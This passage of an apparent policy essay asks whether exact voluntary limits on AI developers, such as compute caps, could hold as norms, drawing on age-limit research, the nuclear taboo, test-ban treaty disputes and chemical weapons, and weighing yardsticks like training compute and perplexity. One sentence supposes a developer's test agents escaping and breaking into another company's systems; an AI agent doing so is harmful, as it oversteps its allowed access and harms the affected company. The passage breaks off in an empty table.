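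Apparently, a number does not gain moral force just because someone proposes it. But the test was hard to pass. Three of the five proposals were more permissive than the law, so conduct on both sides of the proposed line was illegal. In the age-of-consent story, about 90% of participants gave the lowest possible rating on both sides, which left almost no room for a further drop. Only the campaign group and the scientists proposed stricter limits than the law, and the scientists' proposal produced the only full-sized break. People may take a number more seriously when it comes from independent experts, but the evidence for this is weak because the other method found no such break.

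More importantly, nobody in the stories had agreed to follow the unofficial limits. A developer's public commitment to a 50% cap, unlike a petition, gives people a reason to hold the developer to that number. The experiment cannot show how much difference this makes.

Other research suggests that a number can change norms because people learn from it what others expect, without any threat of punishment. Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, in *How Laws Affect the Perception of Norms*, used daily surveys from when the British government introduced its Covid lockdown. The law drastically changed people's beliefs about social distancing norms, mostly by giving them information. *Normative ambiguity, social norms and the expressive power of law* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,913 people, in which the law affected perceived norms most when the situation was morally ambiguous.

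AI is probably more like the lockdown than like teenage drinking in this respect. Most people have firm views about selling alcohol to children, but few have any idea what share of a company's compute should go to capabilities research. If many developers and independent experts endorsed the same figure, it could become the main thing people know about what is acceptable.

### What people do at an age limit

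People can express disapproval in a survey without acting on it, so we also need to check whether exact limits change what they do. *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2009) compares Americans just under 21, the legal drinking age, with those just over it. The older group drank on 21% more days and had a 9% higher death rate. An earlier version (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) found increases of 14% in deaths from motor vehicle accidents, 15% in suicides, and 30% in deaths from alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related causes.

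Injuries follow the same pattern. Carpenter and Dobkin (2017), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States*, found that emergency department visits rose at age 21 by about 71 a year per 10,000 people, and hospital admissions by about 8. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* reports a sharp break at the same age in alcohol use among drivers who died in crashes. Its authors note that some people also leave education or start full-time work around 21, but doubt that this could explain such a sudden change.

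Lowering the drinking age to 18 would lead to about 8 more deaths a year for every 100,000 people aged 18 to 21, according to a review summarised in Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011). This is a large effect for a limit that could have been set at a different age.

However, a 21% increase means that people just under the limit already drank on about 83% as many days as those just over it. The limit therefore prevented only about a sixth of the drinking days that would otherwise have occurred. Part of this reduction must come from shops and bars, which check customers' ages and can lose their licences if they serve minors. The figures show that an exact limit can change conduct, but they don't show that young drinkers feel bound by it.

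People have less reason to help enforce a limit that many others ignore. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson (2014) model a law as a cap on behaviour, enforced partly by people reporting one another. A tighter cap restrains those who obey it but leads more people to break it, and lawbreakers don't report each other. A law that conflicts strongly with existing norms may therefore backfire, and tightening it gradually can work better. By this reasoning, a developer that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research might keep to a cap of 60%, then 55%, more reliably than an immediate cap of 30%. Employees would be more willing to report breaches if most of their colleagues were complying.

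American video game ratings come closer to the situation of AI developers, because they set an exact age without a law. The industry rates some games as suitable only for people aged 17 and over, but no federal law stops a shop from selling them to a 15-year-old. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent games to minors. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission sent teenagers aged 13 to 16 to try to buy games with this rating, and 85% of them succeeded. By 2013, only 13% did. The limit was equally exact in both years, so its precision cannot explain the improvement. Between those years, the commission kept sending in teenagers and publishing the results, and legislators threatened to act if the industry did not. An exact voluntary limit can evidently hold when outsiders regularly check whether companies respect it and the companies fear the consequences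 of ignoring it.

Age limits work much less well when people can misstate their age. Blank, Charles and Sallee's *Do State Laws Affect the Age of Marriage?* examines American laws on the minimum age for marriage. In official marriage records, these laws appeared to delay many young people's weddings, but the effects were much smaller in census data, in which people later reported when they had married. Some couples had married in a state with a lower limit, and others seem to have lied about their ages on the marriage certificate, so the certificates made the laws look much more effective than they were. A developer's own reports of its compute could mislead people in the same way, particularly if it can move work to a partner company that the cap does not cover.

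### Exemptions for people close in age

Legislators have sometimes added exceptions to an age limit for cases that narrowly miss it. Canada's age of consent is 16, but someone aged 14 or 15 can legally consent to sex with a partner who is less than five years older. Many American states have similar exemptions, often called "Romeo and Juliet" laws. England has no such exemption in its statutes, but guidance discourages prosecutors from charging teenagers of similar ages who both consented.

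A strict limit without an exemption can produce punishments that few people will defend. In 2005, a court in Georgia sentenced a young man to ten years in prison for having consensual sexual activity with a 15-year-old girl when he was 17. Legislators reduced the penalty for such cases the following year, and the state's supreme court ordered his release in 2007. The case made the law look unjust, although hardly anyone objected to protecting 15-year-olds from adults.

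It is hard to tell whether exemptions weaken the limit itself, because legislators often make other changes at the same time. Canada, for example, introduced its five-year exemption in the same 2008 law that raised the age of consent from 14 to 16. Repeating the British experiment in Canada could test this. The man in its story was 20, so his conduct would usually be legal in Canada even when the girl was a month under 16. If Canadians still condemned it only when she was under 16, the main limit would have kept its moral force despite the exemption.

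There are also theoretical reasons to think this sort of exemption does little harm. In Lie-Panis and colleagues' model of strict rules, exceptions are dangerous because opportunists can pretend to qualify for them. But someone who claims to be less than five years older than their partner can prove it with two birth certificates. The exemption adds a second exact line, and a partner who is five years and one day older falls outside it.

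The Canadian exemption also does more than allow a margin of error, because it depends on the difference in age, which indicates whether a case involves the sort of exploitation the limit is meant to prevent. A rule that simply tolerated relationships with anyone over 15½ would in effect be an age limit of 15½.

Developers could treat some near misses in the same way. Suppose a company uses 48 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities research, under a cap of 50%. If customers suddenly use 6 fewer units and the company leaves those chips idle, the share rises to 48 out of 94, or 51%, with no increase in capabilities research. An agreement could excuse a company for exceeding the cap if its total compute use has fallen and its capabilities research has not grown. Both conditions are exact, and an auditor could check them from the same records as the cap. An unwritten understanding that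 nobody minds 51% would be riskier, because each observer would have to guess how far the leniency extends.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies covered AI companies, so we can only infer how their findings apply to AI. Age limits have two advantages over voluntary limits on compute. They are legally binding, and a person's age is a documented fact that is the same for every observer. In the game between two witnesses, a norm can hold wherever the line is drawn if everyone sees the same error-free reading.

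A compute cap is more like a speed limit than an age limit. Outsiders would find compute use hard to measure, and a company might exceed the cap by accident. If Lane and colleagues are right about why people are lenient with drivers, people will disapprove mildly of a developer that reaches 51% and more strongly as the excess grows, rather than condemning it at once as they would a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a 17-year-old.

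However, developers could make the cap more like an age limit. If the software that assigns jobs to a company's chips refused to start capabilities research beyond 50%, someone would have to override it to break the cap, so nobody could plausibly call the breach an accident. If an auditor published every breach, that would also have some of the effect of a criminal record, which in the model makes people's opinion of someone drop when they cross the line, even without a fine.

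Anthropic's 14-day promise is already closer to an age limit, because anyone with access to the company's records can count the days since it finished training a model. But the end of training is less definite than a birth, because developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run. A company that wanted to start using a model sooner could choose the earliest date it could defend as the end of training, much as some young couples misstated their ages on marriage certificates.

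## Whether a norm survives near misses: nuclear weapons

Police and courts enforce legal age limits, but nobody can force a nuclear power to keep its weapons out of a war. Even so, no country has used one in a war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In the 81 years since, governments have come close to the line in many ways. They have built nuclear warheads weaker than some ordinary explosions, dug craters with nuclear devices, let radioactive dust drift across borders, and accused each other of testing bombs that were slightly too big. This long history is evidence of how near misses affect a norm, although it is only one case, and luck played some part in it.

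### Why no country has used one

In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically disarmed. Schelling recalls that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo* (Watts, 2013) recounts that President Eisenhower had already told his advisers in February 1953, during the Korean War, that the United States should consider using atomic weapons around Kaesong, where Communist troops were massing. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down the "false distinction" between atomic weapons and all others. By 1964 President Johnson was saying the opposite, that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon and that nations had held back for "19 peril-filled years".

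The simplest explanation for this record is deterrence, the fear that the other side will retaliate. Deterrence explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons on each other, but it explains less well why the United States did not use them in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where each accepted defeat by an enemy that had none. Defenders of deterrence reply that such enemies often had nuclear-armed friends, and that a government might fear setting a precedent for others.

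The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives more weight to morality, arguing that revulsion at the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a taboo. Some leaders came to find nuclear use unthinkable, while others expected that the public would. The political scientists Scott Sagan and T. V. Paul prefer to call it a tradition, a habit of treating nuclear weapons differently that leaders keep up because breaking it would have serious consequences. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) distinguish the taboo from the norm against killing civilians. A nuclear bomb dropped on a warship far out at sea would break the taboo but might not break that norm.

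In October 1953 Dulles said that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo", so he didn't feel it himself but thought that other people did. This suggests that in its early years the norm depended more on what leaders thought others felt than on their own consciences.

### How strongly the public objects

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked a sample of Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional U.S. missile strike on a hypothetical al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. That rose to about 39% when the conventional strike had a 70% chance of success, and to slightly more than half when it had a 45% chance.

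Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked survey respondents to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred it when it would kill two million.

Goddard and Larkin report that follow-up studies found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. Other researchers disagree. Carpenter and Montgomery ran a modified version of the 2017 experiment and found that norms against targeting civilians did hold people back. In several studies, support for nuclear use fell when participants learned about its disadvantages. In a Russian experiment by Smetana and Onderco, participants would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area.

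The American results suggest that most people have some aversion to nuclear weapons but will give it up for a large enough military advantage, which is not how people usually treat a taboo. But participants knew the exact odds, decided alone, and did not have to live with the aftermath. They also reported their own preferences, not what they expected other people to think. In Bicchieri's account, people follow norms because of those expectations, so a norm could survive even if half the public would privately drop it. In the historical war games Pauly studied, officials worried about both retaliation and a reputation for warmongering.

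### Weapons close to the line

Nuclear and conventional explosions overlap in force. In the early 1960s the American army deployed the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that a few soldiers could fire, with the force of about 20 tons of TNT. The largest conventional bomb the United States dropped on Afghanistan, in 2017, had the force of about 11 tons. In 1985 the American military set off more than 4,000 tons of ordinary explosive in New Mexico to imitate a nuclear blast. Governments have not treated these large conventional explosions as breaches of the nuclear norm.

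People have worried from the start that small warheads might be treated as exempt from the norm. In the early 1960s, and again in the 1970s, Americans argued about the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mostly by radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings. Schelling says the main objection was that commanders would be tempted to use such a limited bomb where they would never use a larger one, which would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. President Carter did not deploy it. The Reagan administration later built some, but nobody has used one.

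The same argument has returned with more accurate weapons. The American B61-12 bomb has yield settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15). Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an attack on China's missile silos with older American missiles would kill three to four million people, while accurate low-yield weapons might kill as few as 700. In a 2017 interview, James Cartwright, a retired general who once commanded America's nuclear forces, asked whether such precision made the weapons more usable and answered, "It could be."

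An essay from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, warns that planners in several countries now treat a small nuclear strike as one more step up from a large conventional attack, even though they can neither predict nor control what would follow. The essay quotes a CIA assessment from 2000 that Russia's small, accurate weapons "lower the threshold for first use of nuclear weapons". Others think such weapons make war less likely, because an enemy will believe a threat to use them. Goddard and Larkin show that which view is right depends on why governments have held back from using nuclear weapons so far.

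| If governments have held back because of ... | Small, accurate warheads should make nuclear use ... |
|---|---|
| The damage that retaliation would do | More likely, because both the attack and the response might be limited |
| The belief that the other side really would retaliate | Less likely, because the threat becomes easier to believe |
| A taboo on anything nuclear | No more likely, because size doesn't matter |
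| The rule against killing civilians | More likely, because leaders could say they had respected it |

Goddard and Larkin expect the outcome to depend on who wins the argument. They cite the norm against assassination. Once drones could kill a chosen person at little risk to the attacker, officials could present "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared civilians. This let them claim to honour another norm while breaking the one against assassination, which weakened as a result.

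Nothing similar has happened to the nuclear norm yet. In 2013 Watts judged that the firebreak was narrowing in Russia, Pakistan, India and possibly China, and thought it increasingly possible that someone would use a nuclear weapon within ten or twenty years. No one has in the thirteen years since. But so far governments have only owned small warheads, and the norm never forbade owning them. We don't know what would happen to the norm if a country used one.

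### Peaceful explosions

Governments have also set off nuclear devices for civilian purposes. According to Timerbaev's *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the United States carried out 27 such explosions between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union carried out 124 between 1965 and 1988. Engineers used them to increase the output of gas fields, create underground storage and experiment with digging canals. Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, concedes that a peaceful device is essentially the same as a weapon.

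Critics feared that peaceful nuclear explosions would accustom the world to nuclear blasts and weaken the inhibition against using nuclear weapons in war. There is little sign that the 151 American and Soviet explosions did so. Both countries lost interest, the United States mainly because the economic returns were small and the environmental risks significant. But the exception for peaceful explosions did damage the boundary between countries with the bomb and countries without it. When India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, it called the explosion peaceful, which gave it some cover for crossing that boundary.

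American and Soviet negotiators then had to stop each other from passing off weapons tests as civil engineering. Ifft, deputy head of the American team in 1974, explains in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that they gave up on judging intentions. Instead, each country declared its weapons test sites, and an explosion counted as a weapons test if it took place inside them and as peaceful if it took place anywhere else. The same limit applied to individual explosions in both categories, so a country gained little by mislabelling one.

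This could help with the problem of telling capabilities research from safety research. If developers promised to keep every experiment of either kind below a certain size, a company could not get round the limit by relabelling a capabilities experiment as safety research, as it could if the cap covered capabilities research alone.

### Leaks under the 1963 test ban

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground, unless a test caused "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible (quoted in *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, Federation of American Scientists). Read literally, this allowed no debris to cross a border, but underground tests sometimes leak.

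The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) uses declassified documents to show how the two sides dealt with the leaks. They had never agreed on what counted as debris. The Soviet government included only radioactive particles, while the Americans also included gases. On January 15, 1965, a Soviet test released material that American instruments detected in the Far East. Four days later, Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and said the release might have been a miscalculation. Dobrynin in effect denied that any debris had left the country.

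The United States also had leaks. In April 1966 a test in Nevada sent a radioactive cloud towards the Midwest, and a Soviet military newspaper condemned it. Early the next year American officials proposed talks to reconcile the two readings of the treaty. The Soviet government said it would think about the proposal, but asked the Americans to stop bringing up the incidents because opponents could use them to undermine the treaty. An American document describes what followed as a "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise leaks.

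American officials continued to complain in private. When they protested about two earlier leaks, they also stressed that they still supported the treaty (State Department, *Telegram 57208 From the Department of State to the Embassies*). By June 1975 they were complaining about the 18th and 19th Soviet tests to have sent debris abroad (State Department, *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Soviet officials had replied that they were taking measures to comply, and the Americans answered that they expected the measures to succeed.

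The ban on testing in the atmosphere held, even though the rule about debris showed the same signs of erosion used to judge other norms. Breaches of the debris rule were frequent, and the response to the nineteenth was another polite note. But neither superpower resumed atmospheric tests, and the two countries that had refused to sign also stopped, France in 1974 and China in 1980.

The most likely reason is that nobody wanted a leak. A country gained nothing from one, so a leak was weak evidence of whether it meant to keep its promise, and the other side had no advantage to match. An open-air test would have been deliberate and easy to tell apart from a leak.

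Silence may have protected the treaty from its opponents, but publicity did more to stop the leaks. On December 18, 1970, an American test called Baneberry sent a cloud 8,000 feet into the air, exposed 86 workers to radiation and scattered particles as far as Canada. After it made the front pages, the United States suspended underground testing for six months and put serious effort into containing later tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how, after people in Kazakhstan learned that two Soviet tests had leaked in 1989, a popular movement sprang up to close the test site there, which shut in 1991.

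Leaks from underground tests were common throughout. According to a government count cited in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), 105 of the 723 underground tests the United States conducted between 1961 and 1992 released radioactive material. A release violated the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty only if debris crossed a border.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

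The nearest nuclear equivalent to a cap on compute is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The Soviet weapons ministries had wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests above 1,000 kilotons, three or four of 500, and so on, but that scale would have needed very strict monitoring. The negotiators agreed on everything except the limit and printed the treaty with a blank space for it.

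People who were close to the talks disagree about how the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons. Timerbaev heard from a former deputy of Henry Kissinger's that the American military wanted 600, that Kissinger got this down to 200, and that Nixon then insisted on 150. When the Soviet foreign minister objected that the Americans had already accepted 200, the Soviet premier reportedly told him to sit down and listen. In van der Vink and Paine's version, the American arms control agency recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100, and Kissinger raised it to 150 overnight because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. In both accounts the number came out of haggling and doesn't correspond to any physical change in how a bomb behaves.

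The limit held reasonably well anyway. The US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, but in 1976 each country separately announced that it would respect the limit in the meantime. This was not purely voluntary, because international law also obliged them not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed. But for 14 years neither side had the inspections or data it needed to check the other's compliance.

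Both countries also gave up little by keeping to the limit. The treaty did not take effect until 1976, and both countries used the interval to test large warheads for their next generation of missiles. If AI developers announced a cap well before it began, they might likewise rush through their biggest experiments first.

The negotiators knew that nobody can predict the force of a nuclear test exactly, so they agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the full wording, which adds that such a breach would still be a cause for concern and that either side could ask for consultations. The Americans told the Soviet side that they would review each breach to check that it was not part of a wider attempt to evade the treaty. The "whoops" clause, as officials nicknamed it, did not define how small a breach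 had to be to count as "slight".

### Ten years of accusations

The clause was meant for cases in which everyone knew that a test had been too large, and the real trouble was that nobody could tell. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves they sent through the earth. The formula has the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction,

where M is the strength of the waves on a logarithmic scale, q is the force of the explosion in kilotons, and A and B come from tests of known size. Most of those tests took place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site is cold and hard and carries waves well, so a Soviet test looked much bigger than an identical one in Nevada. The bias correction has to remove this difference. Without it, the Nevada formula turned an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, in 1965, into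 an estimate of 300 kilotons.

In 1976 the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well over the limit. Its scientific advisers agreed the next year that the estimates needed correcting. But to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Soviet tests close to the limit therefore kept showing up as breaches. Van der Vink and Paine write that from 1981 to 1990 American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh replied that the accusers had not allowed properly for geology.

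Even a perfect correction would have left random error. Officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of estimates of a 150-kiloton test would be between 75 and 300 kilotons. Scientists could reduce this error by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If each of n independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, together they are accurate to within a factor K^(1/√n).

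| Methods combined | Accurate to within a factor of | Range of estimates for a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 75 to 300 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 94 to 240 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 100 to 225 |

A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of measuring more than 600. A government that cheated regularly could not count on every test measuring that low. Some officials nevertheless told Congress that a test they measured at 150 kilotons might easily have been 300.

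In a 1988 study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many had estimates above it. This is what one would expect if both countries tested up to the limit but stayed within it, since about half of all estimates for a test of exactly 150 kilotons will be too high. Even if all ten Soviet tests had been real breaches, they would have averaged fewer than one a year, and the "whoops" clause would have excused them if they were slight and accidental.

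Later measurements supported the defence. British seismologists had made a larger allowance for geology and estimated lower yields. Ifft writes that experts eventually accepted the British estimates as more accurate. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its tests on site, using a cable that the shock wave crushed. For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, very close to the results on site. For the American test, the cable method, which Washington preferred to seismology, gave 155 to 163 kilotons. The Soviet news agency announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the legal limit.

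Ifft says we still do not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident. The limit survived this uncertainty in the sense that neither country renounced it. But the accusations delayed ratification and soured talks on a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine think that was the point, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to go on testing and found the uncertainty convenient. (Paine worked for an environmental group that opposed testing, though the congressional study reached similar technical conclusions.)

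The two sides had also agreed in the treaty to exchange data on past tests, which would have removed much of the error, but only after ratification. Senators then refused to ratify the treaty partly because the error was so large. Developers could avoid this problem by starting to share measurements before a limit takes effect, so that they agree on how to measure before anyone has a reason to accuse another developer.

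A limit of zero would not have solved the problem. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, seismologists could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence, but could not reliably tell a muffled test of less than one or two kilotons from mining blasts and small earthquakes. A complete ban is the all-or-none line that Schelling recommends. Krepon's *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo* reprints a passage in which Schelling expects a treaty banning all tests to strengthen the revulsion against nuclear weapons. But the 150-kiloton limit, though arbitrary, was far easier to check than a complete ban.

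### Tear gas and the ban on chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are a less comforting comparison, because armies have several times started with a mild gas and moved on to a worse one. French troops used tear gas in August 1914, and German troops fired tear-gas shells the following January. In April 1915 the Germans released chlorine at Ypres. An 1899 declaration had banned projectiles whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, but Germany's defenders pointed out that the chlorine came from cylinders, not projectiles. In the 1980s Iraq used tear gas on Iranian soldiers before it used mustard gas and nerve agents.

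American forces used thousands of tons of tear gas in Vietnam, often to drive enemy fighters out of tunnels and bunkers, but the war did not escalate to lethal gas. The US government held that the 1925 protocol against gas did not cover tear gas. Most other governments disagreed, and in 1969 the United Nations General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the protocol did cover it. In 1975 President Ford gave up most wartime uses of tear gas. The long argument over this near miss ended with a clearer line when the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned tear gas as a method of warfare but still allowed police to use it.

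That line is under strain again. In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found tear gas in samples from the front in Ukraine. The United States, and later Dutch and German intelligence, accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies the accusation.

Tear gas has probably done more harm to the norm against chemical weapons than leaks did to the test ban, because tear gas is useful in battle. An army that uses it gains ground, which gives the enemy a reason to use it too. Soldiers who see a gas cloud also can't immediately tell whether it is lethal, so they may respond as if it is. These examples may exaggerate the danger, since historians are more likely to remember the times when a mild gas led to a deadly one.

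### The nuclear norm in 2026

The agreements around the nuclear norm have weakened much more than the norm itself. Eliason and Lynch write in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm* that the arms control system built during the Cold War had largely collapsed by 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 and could not be renewed. China is expanding its arsenal quickly and refuses to negotiate about it. Russia has repeatedly threatened nuclear use since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and India and Pakistan threatened each other during four days of fighting in May 2025.

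Accusations about testing have also returned, now about tests too small to detect. American officials said in 2019 that Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard. In autumn 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were testing in secret and that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis". As in the 1980s, a suspicion that nobody could confirm or rule out gave a government a reason to do what some of its members already wanted.

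But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Eliason and Lynch think it would be premature to call the old norms irrelevant. Schelling observed that unspoken conventions can be harder to destroy than written ones, because they exist "in potentially recalcitrant minds rather than on destructible paper". Nuclear threats might even depend on the norm, since Russia's would frighten people much less if they thought of nuclear weapons as ordinary. Still, a government that often threatens to use nuclear weapons but never does may eventually feel that it has to.

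### From nuclear powers to AI companies

Near misses seem to have done the most damage when the country responsible gained from them, as with tear gas, or when nobody could settle what had happened, as with the disputed tests. Accidental leaks and the mere ownership of small warheads did much less damage.

By this measure, a developer whose test agents escape and break into another company's systems is much like a country whose nuclear test leaks. The developer did not want the accident, and its rivals gain nothing by having one too. A developer that uses 51% of its compute for capabilities research under a 50% cap is closer to the army with tear gas, because it keeps what it learns from the extra research. Developers could remove that advantage with a "whoops" clause of their own. For example, a company that reached 51% in one quarter might have to stay at or below 49% in the next.

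Much of the nuclear record does not carry over to companies. A country that used a nuclear weapon could be destroyed in retaliation, while a developer that breaks a promise risks some resignations, lost customers and bad publicity. The more deterrence explains why nuclear weapons have not been used, the less the record applies to AI. The most relevant cases are therefore the wars against enemies without the bomb, in which fear of retaliation was weakest. Even in those wars, leaders faced the decision only a few times in a generation, and everyone would have known at once if they had used a nuclear weapon, whereas developers decide how to use their chips every day, mostly out of sight.

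The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests is a closer match to a norm among AI developers, since it was an arbitrary number that governed frequent technical work. But it bound only two countries, and each could respond to the other without waiting for anyone else. Each could also detect the other's tests from seismic waves, which cross borders whether or not a government cooperates. An AI company's experiments leave much less evidence outside its own data centres.

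A norm may also be more vulnerable when it is new. When Dulles complained about the nuclear taboo in 1953, it was eight years old and he thought he could still get rid of it. Eleven years later, Johnson treated the years of restraint as valuable and believed a single use would destroy them. Schelling wondered whether the tradition would have recovered if President Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, and concluded that we can't know. A breach might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima, or it might have shown that the weapons were useful. The developers' promises to slow down are only months old, so they have no such history to protect them from an early breach.

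## Which AI yardsticks can carry an exact line

When American and Soviet negotiators capped nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, they agreed that explosive yield was the thing to limit, though they disagreed about how to measure it. A kiloton is the same in both countries, and a bomb with a higher yield can usually do more damage. AI has no obvious equivalent measure. Many people in the industry want to "pace" its development, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what that means.

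A good yardstick would let observers agree on whether a developer had crossed the line. It would also track danger closely enough that a developer could not stay within the line and be just as dangerous as one that crossed it. The main candidates are training compute, how well a model predicts text, what the model can do, how long its developer waits before using it, and how the developer divides its compute.

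### Training compute

Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run with the formula

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶. A developer can work this out before training starts and choose which side of a line to be on.

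Legislators have already drawn exact lines based on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶. Developers may cross either line, but they take on extra duties if they do. In Europe, a developer can also argue that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model under it does. The number guides oversight, much like the 8 kg of plutonium around which nuclear inspectors plan their visits.

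The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. California's definition includes compute from these later stages, but some cases remain hard to count. For example, a developer might use a huge model to generate training data for a small one. If the huge model's compute isn't counted, the small model looks far less advanced than it is. If it is counted, and the same data was used to train twenty other small models, someone must decide how to divide the compute among them. A model can also improve its answers by thinking for longer, which uses compute only after training.

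Efficiency is a bigger problem. As Epoch AI points out, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. A fixed compute cap therefore gets looser every year, even if nobody changes or breaks it. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a cap of 10²⁶ would by then allow models that would take 9 × 10²⁶ today.

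Developers can correct for this by counting "effective compute", which gives extra weight to operations that better methods have made more productive. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required new tests after each fourfold rise in effective compute. But a developer can only tell how much more productive its methods have become by comparing its models' performance, so it still needs a way to measure that.

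### Perplexity

One such yardstick is how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Researchers give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that really came next. Loss is the average of −ln p, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5, equivalent to picking at random from 2.5 equally likely tokens. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2.

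Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on November 22 that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process. Pachocki therefore proposed basing common limits on perplexity and, as a first step, published OpenAI's own scores. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

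On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They thought the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the threshold should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. The proposal has a scale but no number, as the 1974 test ban treaty did before the leaders filled in its blank.

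Choosing the number would be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. If the labs had frozen loss near GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress over those years, because that progress came from later training.

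Kaplan's main objection in Anthropic's December 4 reply was that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the reply, gives the reply's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

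| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
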